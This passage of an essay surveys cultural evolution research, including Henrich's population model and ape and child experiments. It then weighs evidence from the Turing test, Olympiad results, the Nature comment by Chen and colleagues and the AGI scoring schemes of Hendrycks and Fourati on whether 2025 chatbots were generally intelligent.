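So a technique can improve over generations while the people using it understand it no better. The experiment does not show that intelligence was unnecessary. The students intuitively favoured arrangements that gave the wheel a good start, so their trials were far from random. Derex and colleagues say that these intuitions certainly sped up the improvement, but cannot tell whether the intuitions came from an inborn sense of physics, experience or school. A wheel with two relevant properties is also much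 simpler than a bow, let alone a city's water supply. Improvement by small steps may be slower when most changes make things worse.

### Tasmania and the size of a population

If knowledge survives by copying, the number of people who can copy it may matter. The best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia around 10,000 years ago. Its people's tools seem to have become simpler afterwards. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older deposits but not in the most recent ones. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and cultural evolution* (2004) offers an explanation that requires no change in anyone's intelligence.

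In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is:

change = −*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* measures how far a typical copy falls short, and *β* measures how much copies vary. A larger population is more likely to produce an exceptional copy. If *α* is seven times *β*, skill declines in a population of fewer than about 620 learners and grows in a larger one. If a harder skill makes *α* nine times *β*, the threshold rises to about 4,550. A shrinking population could therefore lose difficult techniques while keeping simple ones.

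In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues challenged this explanation, objecting that such models depend on doubtful assumptions about how people learn. Studies of foraging peoples suggest that children acquire many skills from their parents, whereas learners in Henrich's model can pick out the best performer in the whole population. If everyone copied only a parent, adding families would make little difference to the average skill level. Vaesen and colleagues also argued that neither the archaeological record nor studies of recent foragers consistently link larger populations with more complex technology.

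These objections weaken the formula as an account of Tasmania, where a change of diet or climate might also have made some tools less useful. They apply much less to the Polar Inuit. Their tools were clearly useful, since people took them up again at once, and had disappeared after the people who knew how to make them died.

### Children, apes and monkeys on the same tests

Experiments with young children and other primates can help separate what humans are born able to do from what they later learn at school. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave sixteen tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution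 by watching. The team reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should lead by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
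| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning and communicating in cultural groups, and that most other distinctively human abilities develop from these. The result counts against the idea that two-year-olds are better than apes at everything. It is weaker evidence about adults, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead, and some of the later human advantage in reasoning could come from that growth.

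The social average also depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstrated solution, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 68% and the chimpanzees about 48%, which would roughly halve the gap. And the children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

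The primatologist Frans de Waal also objected that humans tested both the toddlers and the apes, so only the toddlers worked with their own species, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found no sign that the tester's species mattered, and that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects. Shyness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the toddlers' advantage, but an ape at ease with a human may still find a human harder to read than another ape.

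In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) looked for step-by-step improvement using a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys received carrot, then apple, then grapes. Children aged three and four received increasingly attractive stickers.

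After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. Giving other groups a trained chimpanzee to watch did not help much. Two capuchins reached the second stage in 53 hours, and none reached the third. Fifteen of the 35 children reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

The team also counted 23 occasions on which one child taught another, always with words such as "push that button there", and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no teaching or voluntary gifts among the other animals. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received teaching or gifts or had mostly copied what others did. Seven of the eight who solved nothing had none of this support. The team found no evidence that theft, bullying or contentment with small rewards had held the animals back.

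Dean and colleagues infer that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success. They point out that the child who teaches or gives is not the child who learns, so the learner's cleverness can't explain the pattern. But the 15 top solvers all came from five of the eight groups. A group of friends, or a group with a talkative child, might have produced more teaching, more gifts and more solutions even if none of these caused the others. Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* quotes another researcher, Horner, who thinks the data do not show that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture altogether. She says chimpanzees can imitate and help each other but take longer to invent and spread a new behaviour.

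### Is cumulative culture unique to humans?

Two experiments from 2024 strengthen the case for that caution. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box that took two steps to open, with a reward only after the second. Bees did not solve it on their own, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. But a third of the untrained bees that watched a demonstrator learned to open the box without receiving that extra reward.

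Van Leeuwen and colleagues reported something similar in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. For three months, 66 chimpanzees in two groups had everything they needed to work a puzzle box, and none did. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

These results refute the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to discover alone. They are weaker evidence that animals could build up a technology, because in both cases people designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives a longer list of shared abilities and notes that most of the supposedly unique features of human cultural learning have now been found in other species, with humans at the high end of a continuum.

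In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman accept that animals can accumulate cultural changes and pass them on accurately. They think human culture is different because it has no apparent limit on what it can come to include. They suggest that this may depend on being able to think through long sequences of actions with smaller goals inside them, as when someone making breakfast has to find a bowl before pouring the cereal.

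"Open-ended" describes the difference better than "cumulative" does, but open-endedness is hard to measure because nobody can observe that a tradition will never run out of new possibilities. Chimpanzee culture might have a firm limit, or it might change too slowly for anyone to have seen it change much. Humans learned skills from others but also kept finding skills that nobody had yet demonstrated, which is the important point for the comparison with chatbots.

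Civilisation therefore depended on individual minds and culture together, and can't be divided into a separate share for each. Chimpanzees brought up by people have made little of human culture, and Franklin's men starved for lack of local knowledge even though they had human minds. Whiten and Erdal (2012), in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, call the explanation based on intelligence and technology "compelling, yet insufficient", and add cooperation, equality, understanding of other minds, language and culture. Pinker disagrees with Boyd's group about whether individual intelligence or culture came first and which contributed more, but both accounts require individuals who can learn a great deal from others and a community that has something to teach.

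### The late start of civilisation

The oldest fossils usually assigned to our species are about 300,000 years old. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and the first cities appeared in Mesopotamia between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, so for about 98% of our species' existence nobody lived in a city. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by organisms with no cultural learning and little intelligence.

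The earliest humans might have lacked some ability that evolved later, but this can't explain the whole delay before civilisation. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *From hominins to humans* refers to a continuing debate among archaeologists about the long gap between the first people with modern anatomy and the later appearance of modern behaviour. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, and populations that had long lived apart later took up farming independently in Asia and the Americas. It is more likely that their common ancestors already had the necessary abilities than that each population evolved them separately. Civilisation therefore needed not only those abilities but also a stock of knowledge, enough people, a suitable climate and a great deal of time.

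It is therefore unfair to say that a chatbot lacks the abilities behind civilisation just because it has not produced one. A forager of 40,000 years ago would fail the same test. It is also unfair to ask whether GPT-5 could build a civilisation alone, because no human could. A single person would struggle to make even a good Arctic coat without instruction. It is more reasonable to compare a chatbot with one member of a human community, who learns what others know, uses it, sometimes improves it and passes it on.

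That standard is still high. Franklin could have sought out the Netsilik, as Amundsen did, learned from them, and remembered the lessons the following winter. A system that could not learn and remember in this way would lack an ability that civilisation needed in a great many of its members, even if no single member needed every ability that civilisation required. It is a separate question whether chatbots are better seen as members of a community or as a new means of storing and spreading what people know.

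### Seven abilities

There is no agreed list of what civilisation required. Pothos and Widdows suggest that the greatest human achievements need language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They believe that other animals have all of these except complex language. Neither niche theory relies on self-awareness, and the experiments with children and animals did not measure it. A working list drawn from those theories and experiments has seven overlapping requirements, some of which chimpanzees meet to a degree.

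1. Learning from others through language. Amundsen's survival, the toddlers' lead in copying and the spoken instructions at the puzzle box all support the importance of learning from others. The part played by language is less certain. Boyd and colleagues report that adults in many small societies discourage children's questions and seldom explain, so children learn mainly by watching. Pinker, in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, also acknowledges that his theory of how language evolved is controversial.

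2. Reasoning about new situations. Pinker's hunters have to find an animal they can't see, and even Boyd's group grants humans an advantage in causal reasoning. How much of it civilisation needed is one of the main points in dispute, since the students in the wheel experiment made progress without understanding more.

3. Lasting memory. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherer men, whose production of food peaks at about 32, long after they reach full size, which suggests that hunting takes many years to learn. People who exchange favours also have to remember who did what. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, stress accurate transmission, which fails if people forget what they have learned. Few would dispute the need for memory, but it isn't distinctively human. In Herrmann's simple test of memory for places, chimpanzees did as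 well as children. Writing can also take over part of the work.

4. Long plans. The Inuit had to take caribou skins in autumn to have proper clothes in winter, and a farmer has to save seed from one year to sow the next. The direct evidence here is thin, because the puzzle box took three steps and none of these experiments required a plan lasting weeks. Morgan and Feldman's idea about long sequences with smaller goals inside them would make this ability central, but it is still a hypothesis.

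5. Cooperation. Inuit hunters watched many seal holes at once by working in teams, and the children at the puzzle box gave away rewards that they could have kept. Cities depend on cooperation among strangers, which according to Pinker does not come naturally and requires people to extend habits formed among family and allies. Researchers disagree about how far chimpanzees fall short, and about whether generosity helped the children to learn or only went along with it.

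6. Improving inherited knowledge. The kayak keel and the wheel are examples, and without this ability culture would preserve techniques but never advance. It is also the hardest to assign to an individual, because a useful change may be an accident that others notice and keep. Bees and chimpanzees can learn what they could not invent, but there is no comparable evidence that they go on to improve it repeatedly.

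7. Making and handling physical things. Pinker notes that grasping hands and upright walking came before the expansion of the brain, and suggests that hands made it worthwhile to imagine new tools. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* goes further and traces both tool use and language to the control of reaching. Civilisation certainly needed people who could make things, but this is the most doubtful entry as a part of intelligence. The chimpanzees were far better than the toddlers with a stick, and a person who cannot move their hands can still design a bridge for others to build.

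## What is the best case that chatbots of 2025 were generally intelligent?

People who think the chatbots of 2025 were generally intelligent rely mainly on the breadth of what they could do. GPT-5, for example, could translate a letter, write a computer program, explain a tax form and attempt a mathematical proof. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made an early version of this case in 2023, when chatbots were much weaker, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. In 2025, a Turing test and the International Mathematical Olympiad provided well-known new evidence for it.

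### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, each claiming to be the human, and then says which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran this game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. They released their first results in March 2025 and the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026.

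Interrogators had five minutes to question a person and a machine side by side on a split screen. The machine was GPT-4.5 (then OpenAI's newest large model), the older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. In some games the language model received only basic information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others it was also told to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time.

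| How often interrogators took the machine for the human | Students | Online participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, so interrogators picked it more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%).

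This is good evidence that a chatbot could follow a casual conversation and keep up a character, but poor evidence about its reasoning, because interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Noticing that a witness didn't know something was one of the clues that most often led interrogators to the right verdict, so a machine did better by hiding what it knew. GPT-4o could do far more than ELIZA but won no more often. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

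Jones and Bergen don't think the models won by simple tricks alone, since to win, a model had to seem more human than a person in a direct comparison. But the human witnesses had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done equally well with one.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad is a much harder test of reasoning. School students from more than 100 countries have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In the first problem of 2025, contestants had to cover a triangular grid of points with straight lines, using as many lines as there are points along one side, and find how many of the lines can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. Someone who tries a few small grids may guess the answer, which is 0, 1 or 3. The hard part is proving that no other number is possible, however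 large the grid.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. Of the 630 students who took part, 26 did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). OpenAI's model worked under the students' time limits without tools or internet access. OpenAI said that three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025).

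The Olympiad's own coordinators marked the proofs from Google's Gemini model by the criteria they used for students, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google had trained this version further on mathematical proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The coordinators confirmed only that the answers were correct. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used or whether people helped.

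According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. That makes the medals less surprising, but it also means that AI had this ability before July. The ability also extended beyond mathematics. In September, another advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest and solved a problem that no student team solved, according to Breuer (2025), *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

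These systems were experimental, although Google sold its subscribers a lighter version of its model. A member of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that the new methods were not in GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 16 points on the same Olympiad, three short of a bronze medal, when Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested it for *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new contests. It earned nearly full marks on the fifth problem and none on the second or sixth. The testers helped it by generating 32 attempts at each problem and having the model choose the best in a knockout tournament. A judge who looked at some of the raw attempts from the models in the test guessed that scores would probably have been below 10% without this selection.

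GPT-5 did far better when it only had to give a numerical answer. It averaged 91% on four American contests from 2025. Balunovic and colleagues had human results for two of them. GPT-5 scored 95% on one, where the top 1% of contestants scored 84%, and 88% on the other, where the top 1% scored 67%. OpenAI released GPT-5 after these contests, so its training text could have included some of the problems, although most of that text was older.

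Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much better results from the same model. Their harness prompts the model for a proof and then for an improved version. It then instructs the model to act as a strict examiner, list every error or gap, and use the list to revise the proof. The harness accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. Huang and Yang report that GPT-5 solved five of the six problems this way. They assessed the results themselves, but *MathArena* independently ran the harness on a university contest, using a version of Gemini that Google already sold to the public. Gemini's score rose from 58% to 95%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants.

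The chatbots sold in 2025 could do more than they showed when someone just typed in a question, but people had to find the procedure that brought out the extra ability. The same was true in the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 won with a persona that the researchers had written and usually lost without it. Benjamin Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what doing so would take. Students have coaches too, so needing this help doesn't show that the ability was fake, but some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the instructions.

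### The argument of Chen and colleagues

In February 2026 four academics argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already had general intelligence. They were Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of science; Mikhail Belkin, who studies machine learning; Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist who was not part of the Turing test study; and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. This report's description of their argument is based on Erika Johnson's account for the University of California and on the passages that readers quoted and disputed at Daily Nous.

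Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They assume that humans have it, and set aside LeCun's view that even humans don't. They say there is no exact threshold, but that we recognise clear cases. For example, a person has it and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at sums.

We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from what they say, what they do and which problems they solve, and we become more confident as the evidence builds up. Chen and colleagues ask us to judge machines in the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

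- At the level of the Turing test, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold at olympiads, solves problems at the level of a doctorate in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the leading language models have reached the first two. Hardly any human reaches the third, so it would be unfair to require it of a machine.

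GPT-5 did not clearly reach the expert tier on its own, because it failed to win a bronze medal at the Olympiad. But the argument can still hold, because most people would score nothing on those problems and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If an ordinary adult needs only ordinary competence in many fields to count as generally intelligent, GPT-5's wide knowledge and fluent conversation are already considerable evidence that it qualifies, and its contest results are additional evidence.

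Chen and colleagues also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection. Chatbots make things up, but people also have false memories and state them with confidence. Elisa Freschi, a Daily Nous reader, replies that chatbots make quite different mistakes from people. Another reader adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, and that a chatbot's errors are much harder to predict. This is a fair complaint about GPT-5, which often gave wrong answers to factual questions when it couldn't search the web, but it may not apply to every language model. OpenAI's experimental model offered no solution to the sixth Olympiad problem, and its developers saw that as an early sign that it could detect when it didn't have an answer.

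### Does it matter how a machine produces its answers?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists every possible conversation with a sensible reply. A machine that merely found the right line in the table would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent, and only the people who wrote the table would deserve credit for its replies.

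No one could build such a table. Messages in Jones and Bergen's game could be up to 300 characters long, and an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10⁴⁴³ different messages of that length, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So GPT-5 must have computed most of its replies instead of looking them up. Maudlin knows that the table is impossible, but he only needs it to show that something unintelligent could give good answers. If so, he argues, a smaller unintelligent system might give them too. He also says that language models are such systems, but that is the claim in dispute, and the table doesn't establish it.

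His other point is stronger. If you saw an apple in a shop, you would normally take it for real fruit at a glance. You would look harder if you knew that many people had been making imitation apples and that the shop might stock them. In the same way, Maudlin says, it isn't prejudice to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person when we know that engineers built the machine to produce humanlike text. Probability theory supports him:

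odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if intelligent ÷ chance of this result if not)

A correct proof can be much weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a student. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver who understands the mathematics has a 50% chance of writing a correct proof. If a student alone in an examination room has a 0.1% chance of writing one without understanding it, a correct proof multiplies the odds that the student understands by 500. If a machine that has absorbed a vast amount of mathematics has a 10% chance of writing it without understanding, the same proof multiplies the odds by only 5. The machine's proof is still some evidence, and it is stronger if the problem is new. The Olympiad's organisers try to reject any problem that resembles a known one, so its results are stronger evidence than a good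 mark on a familiar exam. Those results also make it harder to maintain that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine their training text and must therefore fail at anything truly new.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the difference between minds and machines. He says that we don't fully know how human minds work, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do. But we do know how language models work, because people designed them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. He thinks this explains everything they do, so we needn't suppose that they understand anything. In his view, showing that a machine has general intelligence would require showing that its known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

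By this standard no machine could ever qualify, because a mechanism produces everything a machine does, yet Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would no longer count as intelligent either. "It predicts tokens" describes what engineers trained the network to do, but leaves open whether the network does it by memorising phrases or by working something out. Leon Bergen says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Maudlin's version is better because it requires only stronger evidence, which better tests could provide.

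The general intelligence that made civilisation possible depends more on coping with situations for which nobody has already supplied an answer than on understanding things as a person does. Boats that float and crops that grow would support a city whatever had designed them. The look-up table can't cope with new situations, because somebody has to solve each problem before writing down its solution.

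### Goals, bodies and slow learning

Will Conner, another participant in the discussion, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues agree that current models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, but deny that intelligence requires these abilities. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering every question correctly but doing nothing unless asked. Conner thinks their view needs much more argument.

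The oracle is a good example of intelligence without ambition, but it needs someone to bring it questions. Jens Reimer set out to steady the Greenland kayak before anyone knew that a keel was the answer. A community of oracles would not have started on the problem until somebody asked. People brought GPT-5 plenty of questions, though, and once it had a task, it could set smaller goals of its own, such as finding and fixing the bug that stopped a program from running. It could take part in work that people had begun without choosing its own purposes. Its lack of initiative was a limitation, but it hardly rules out that GPT-5 could be a useful member of a human community.

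Chen and colleagues also reject the idea that intelligence requires a body. They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replies that if general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, it should include those that involve controlling a body. Story finds it odd to dismiss these tasks as human-centred when the definition is itself based on humans.

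Conner adds that people who think a body is necessary are usually concerned with feedback from the world, and that Hawking had a body too. He could see and hear, and had run about like other children before his illness. His case shows that an adult can do physics without moving much, but not that a mind could learn what he knew about space and objects from text alone. David Duffy points out in the same discussion that language models were still limited in spatial reasoning, which infants and animals depend on. He thinks this weakness may prove as temporary as chatbots' earlier trouble with arithmetic. For civilisation, lacking a body is a weak objection, since other people can do the building.

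The last objection is that the models need far more data than people do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, well over 100,000 times as much. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who got there in a year. Freschi thinks the gap is too large to dismiss this way, and that the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns while a language model relies on sheer quantity.

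The reply about chess works only if the question is how well someone plays now. If both players had to learn a new game every year, the fast learner would master each one while the slow learner was still a beginner. Building civilisation was more like having to learn new games. The first people to farm or smelt copper had no libraries to consult, and had to make each early discovery from a small number of observations.

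Freschi's explanation doesn't follow, though. A trained model can pick up a made-up word or a new rule from one or two examples in a conversation, so it must recognise some patterns quickly. Children also start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and part of a model's training could count as a substitute for that. The most important comparison is between a person and a model that has finished training, when both meet something new.

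### Does the argument reach the civilisation sense?

Chen and colleagues argue that a machine with GPT-5's abilities deserves the same credit as a person who could do the same things. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's reply, accepts that current AI may have human-level intelligence in one sense and lack it in another. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a system can have many of them without having the rest.

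If a stranger talks sensibly for 15 minutes and solves a difficult problem, we can safely assume that she will remember the meeting tomorrow, could learn a new trade over the next few years and can keep a promise until the spring. We don't test for these abilities because almost everyone who can talk sensibly and solve difficult problems has them. A machine that can do both won't necessarily have them. Its behaviour in a test may be as good a guide as a person's to the abilities the test uses, but it is a much poorer guide to those the test leaves out.

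Passing the Turing test and Olympiad tests of 2025 is good evidence of flexible individual competence, especially in using language and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Civilisation drew on both of those abilities, but it also drew on lasting memory and long plans, which these tests did not measure. The Turing test lasted 15 minutes at most, and an Olympiad session lasts an afternoon. Neither required a contestant to remember anything from the week before, work with others on a long project, or improve a technique and teach it to a successor.

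Chen and colleagues complain, with some reason, that companies won't call AI general until it learns instantly and makes revolutionary discoveries, a standard few people could meet. But a human apprentice who learns slowly and may never discover anything still knows more at the end of the year than at the start, and it is reasonable to ask the same of a machine.

Duffy replies by comparing language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave a person almost unable to form new memories. Such a person may forget a visitor within minutes and still talk well and reason soundly. Duffy doesn't think this deficit shows a lack of general intelligence, and he is right about any one individual. A chatbot whose weights no longer change is in a similar position, relying on whatever notes people or software keep for it. But the patient learned to speak and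 work before falling ill, from people with sound memories. If everyone had been born with the condition, nobody could have spent years learning to hunt, and the Polar Inuit could not have relearned how to make kayaks.

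## Can great strengths make up for missing abilities?

Like a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, GPT-5 had great strengths but almost no ability to form lasting memories. Researchers often call such an uneven profile "jagged". A jagged system might know more than any professor yet forget everyone it talked to yesterday. Giving it an overall score is hard because the scorer has to decide how far the knowledge makes up for the forgetting.

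### Ten areas worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities into broader ones, with *g* at the top.

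Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100 in an area means the system can do everything in that area that a highly proficient, well-educated adult can do.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 80 | 90 |
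| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning on the spot | Work out a hidden rule from examples | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
| Memory storage | Summarise the end of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
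| Vision | Find the way through a picture of a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | Write down a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a signal | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, its predecessor from 2023, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. It scored zero for storage because it did not keep learning as it was used. For retrieval, both models got no marks for avoiding made-up facts.

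These figures are less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed test, and they expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. They also tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT's automatic mode, where a router chose which model answered, so the strongest reasoning model might have scored higher. Their project website gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so we can't tell from it whether later models have gained the abilities GPT-5 lacked.

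Adding up the scores for each area lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. A system with no lasting memory but full marks in the other nine areas would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it. They compare a mind to an engine, which is held back by its weakest parts however good the others are, and recommend publishing the score for each area alongside the total. They also warn against mistaking workarounds for abilities. Engineers can give a model a very long text to compensate for its lack of lasting memory, or connect it to a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Both help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the long text to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

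### A stricter average

Fares Fourati of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology thinks the total itself should register the imbalance. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ it is:

mean = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/*p*)

The number *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is even lower when the scores are uneven. Someone who scores 90 at one ability and 10 at another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while someone who scores 50 at both gets 50 on all three.

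Fourati computes the mean for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, though he starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of the published 57%.

The difficulty comes from GPT-5's zero for memory storage. With the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the other nine multiply to:

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00726

Multiplying this by zero gives zero, so the geometric mean of GPT-5's profile is 0, the same as for a system that can do nothing. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with what he calls a floor, 0.000001. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result is the tenth root of 0.00726 × 0.000001, which is about 0.153, or 15%. But he defines his scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where the same floor is a hundred times smaller relative to the other scores, and the result is about 10%. His published figure of 16% fits the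 scale from 0 to 1.

| Memory storage score used | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| A true zero | 57 | 0 |
| 0.000001 on a scale of 0 to 100 | 57 | 10 |
| 0.000001 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 57 | 15 |
| One point out of 100 | 57 | 39 |
| 30 points out of 100 | 60 | 54 |

No memory test could reliably distinguish the scores in the first four rows, yet their geometric means range from 0 to 39. The overall measure has the same problem. With the published profile, it is about 23% if the floor is 0.000001 on the scale from 0 to 1, and about 36% if the floor is 0.01. That 13-point difference is not much smaller than the 17 points by which GPT-5 outscored GPT-4, though the choice of floor has nothing to do with either model.

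The last row is more informative because no score in it is near zero, so the floor no longer matters. Fourati imagines a later model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30 in memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, while the overall measure would rise from about 23% to about 54%. The measure therefore gives the most credit for repairing the worst gap, as Fourati intends. But whether a little memory would make GPT-5 more than twice as general depends on what the memory would allow it to do, which the formula doesn't measure.

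Fourati supports his figure of 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which one version of the model scored about 10% and another 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely they matched.

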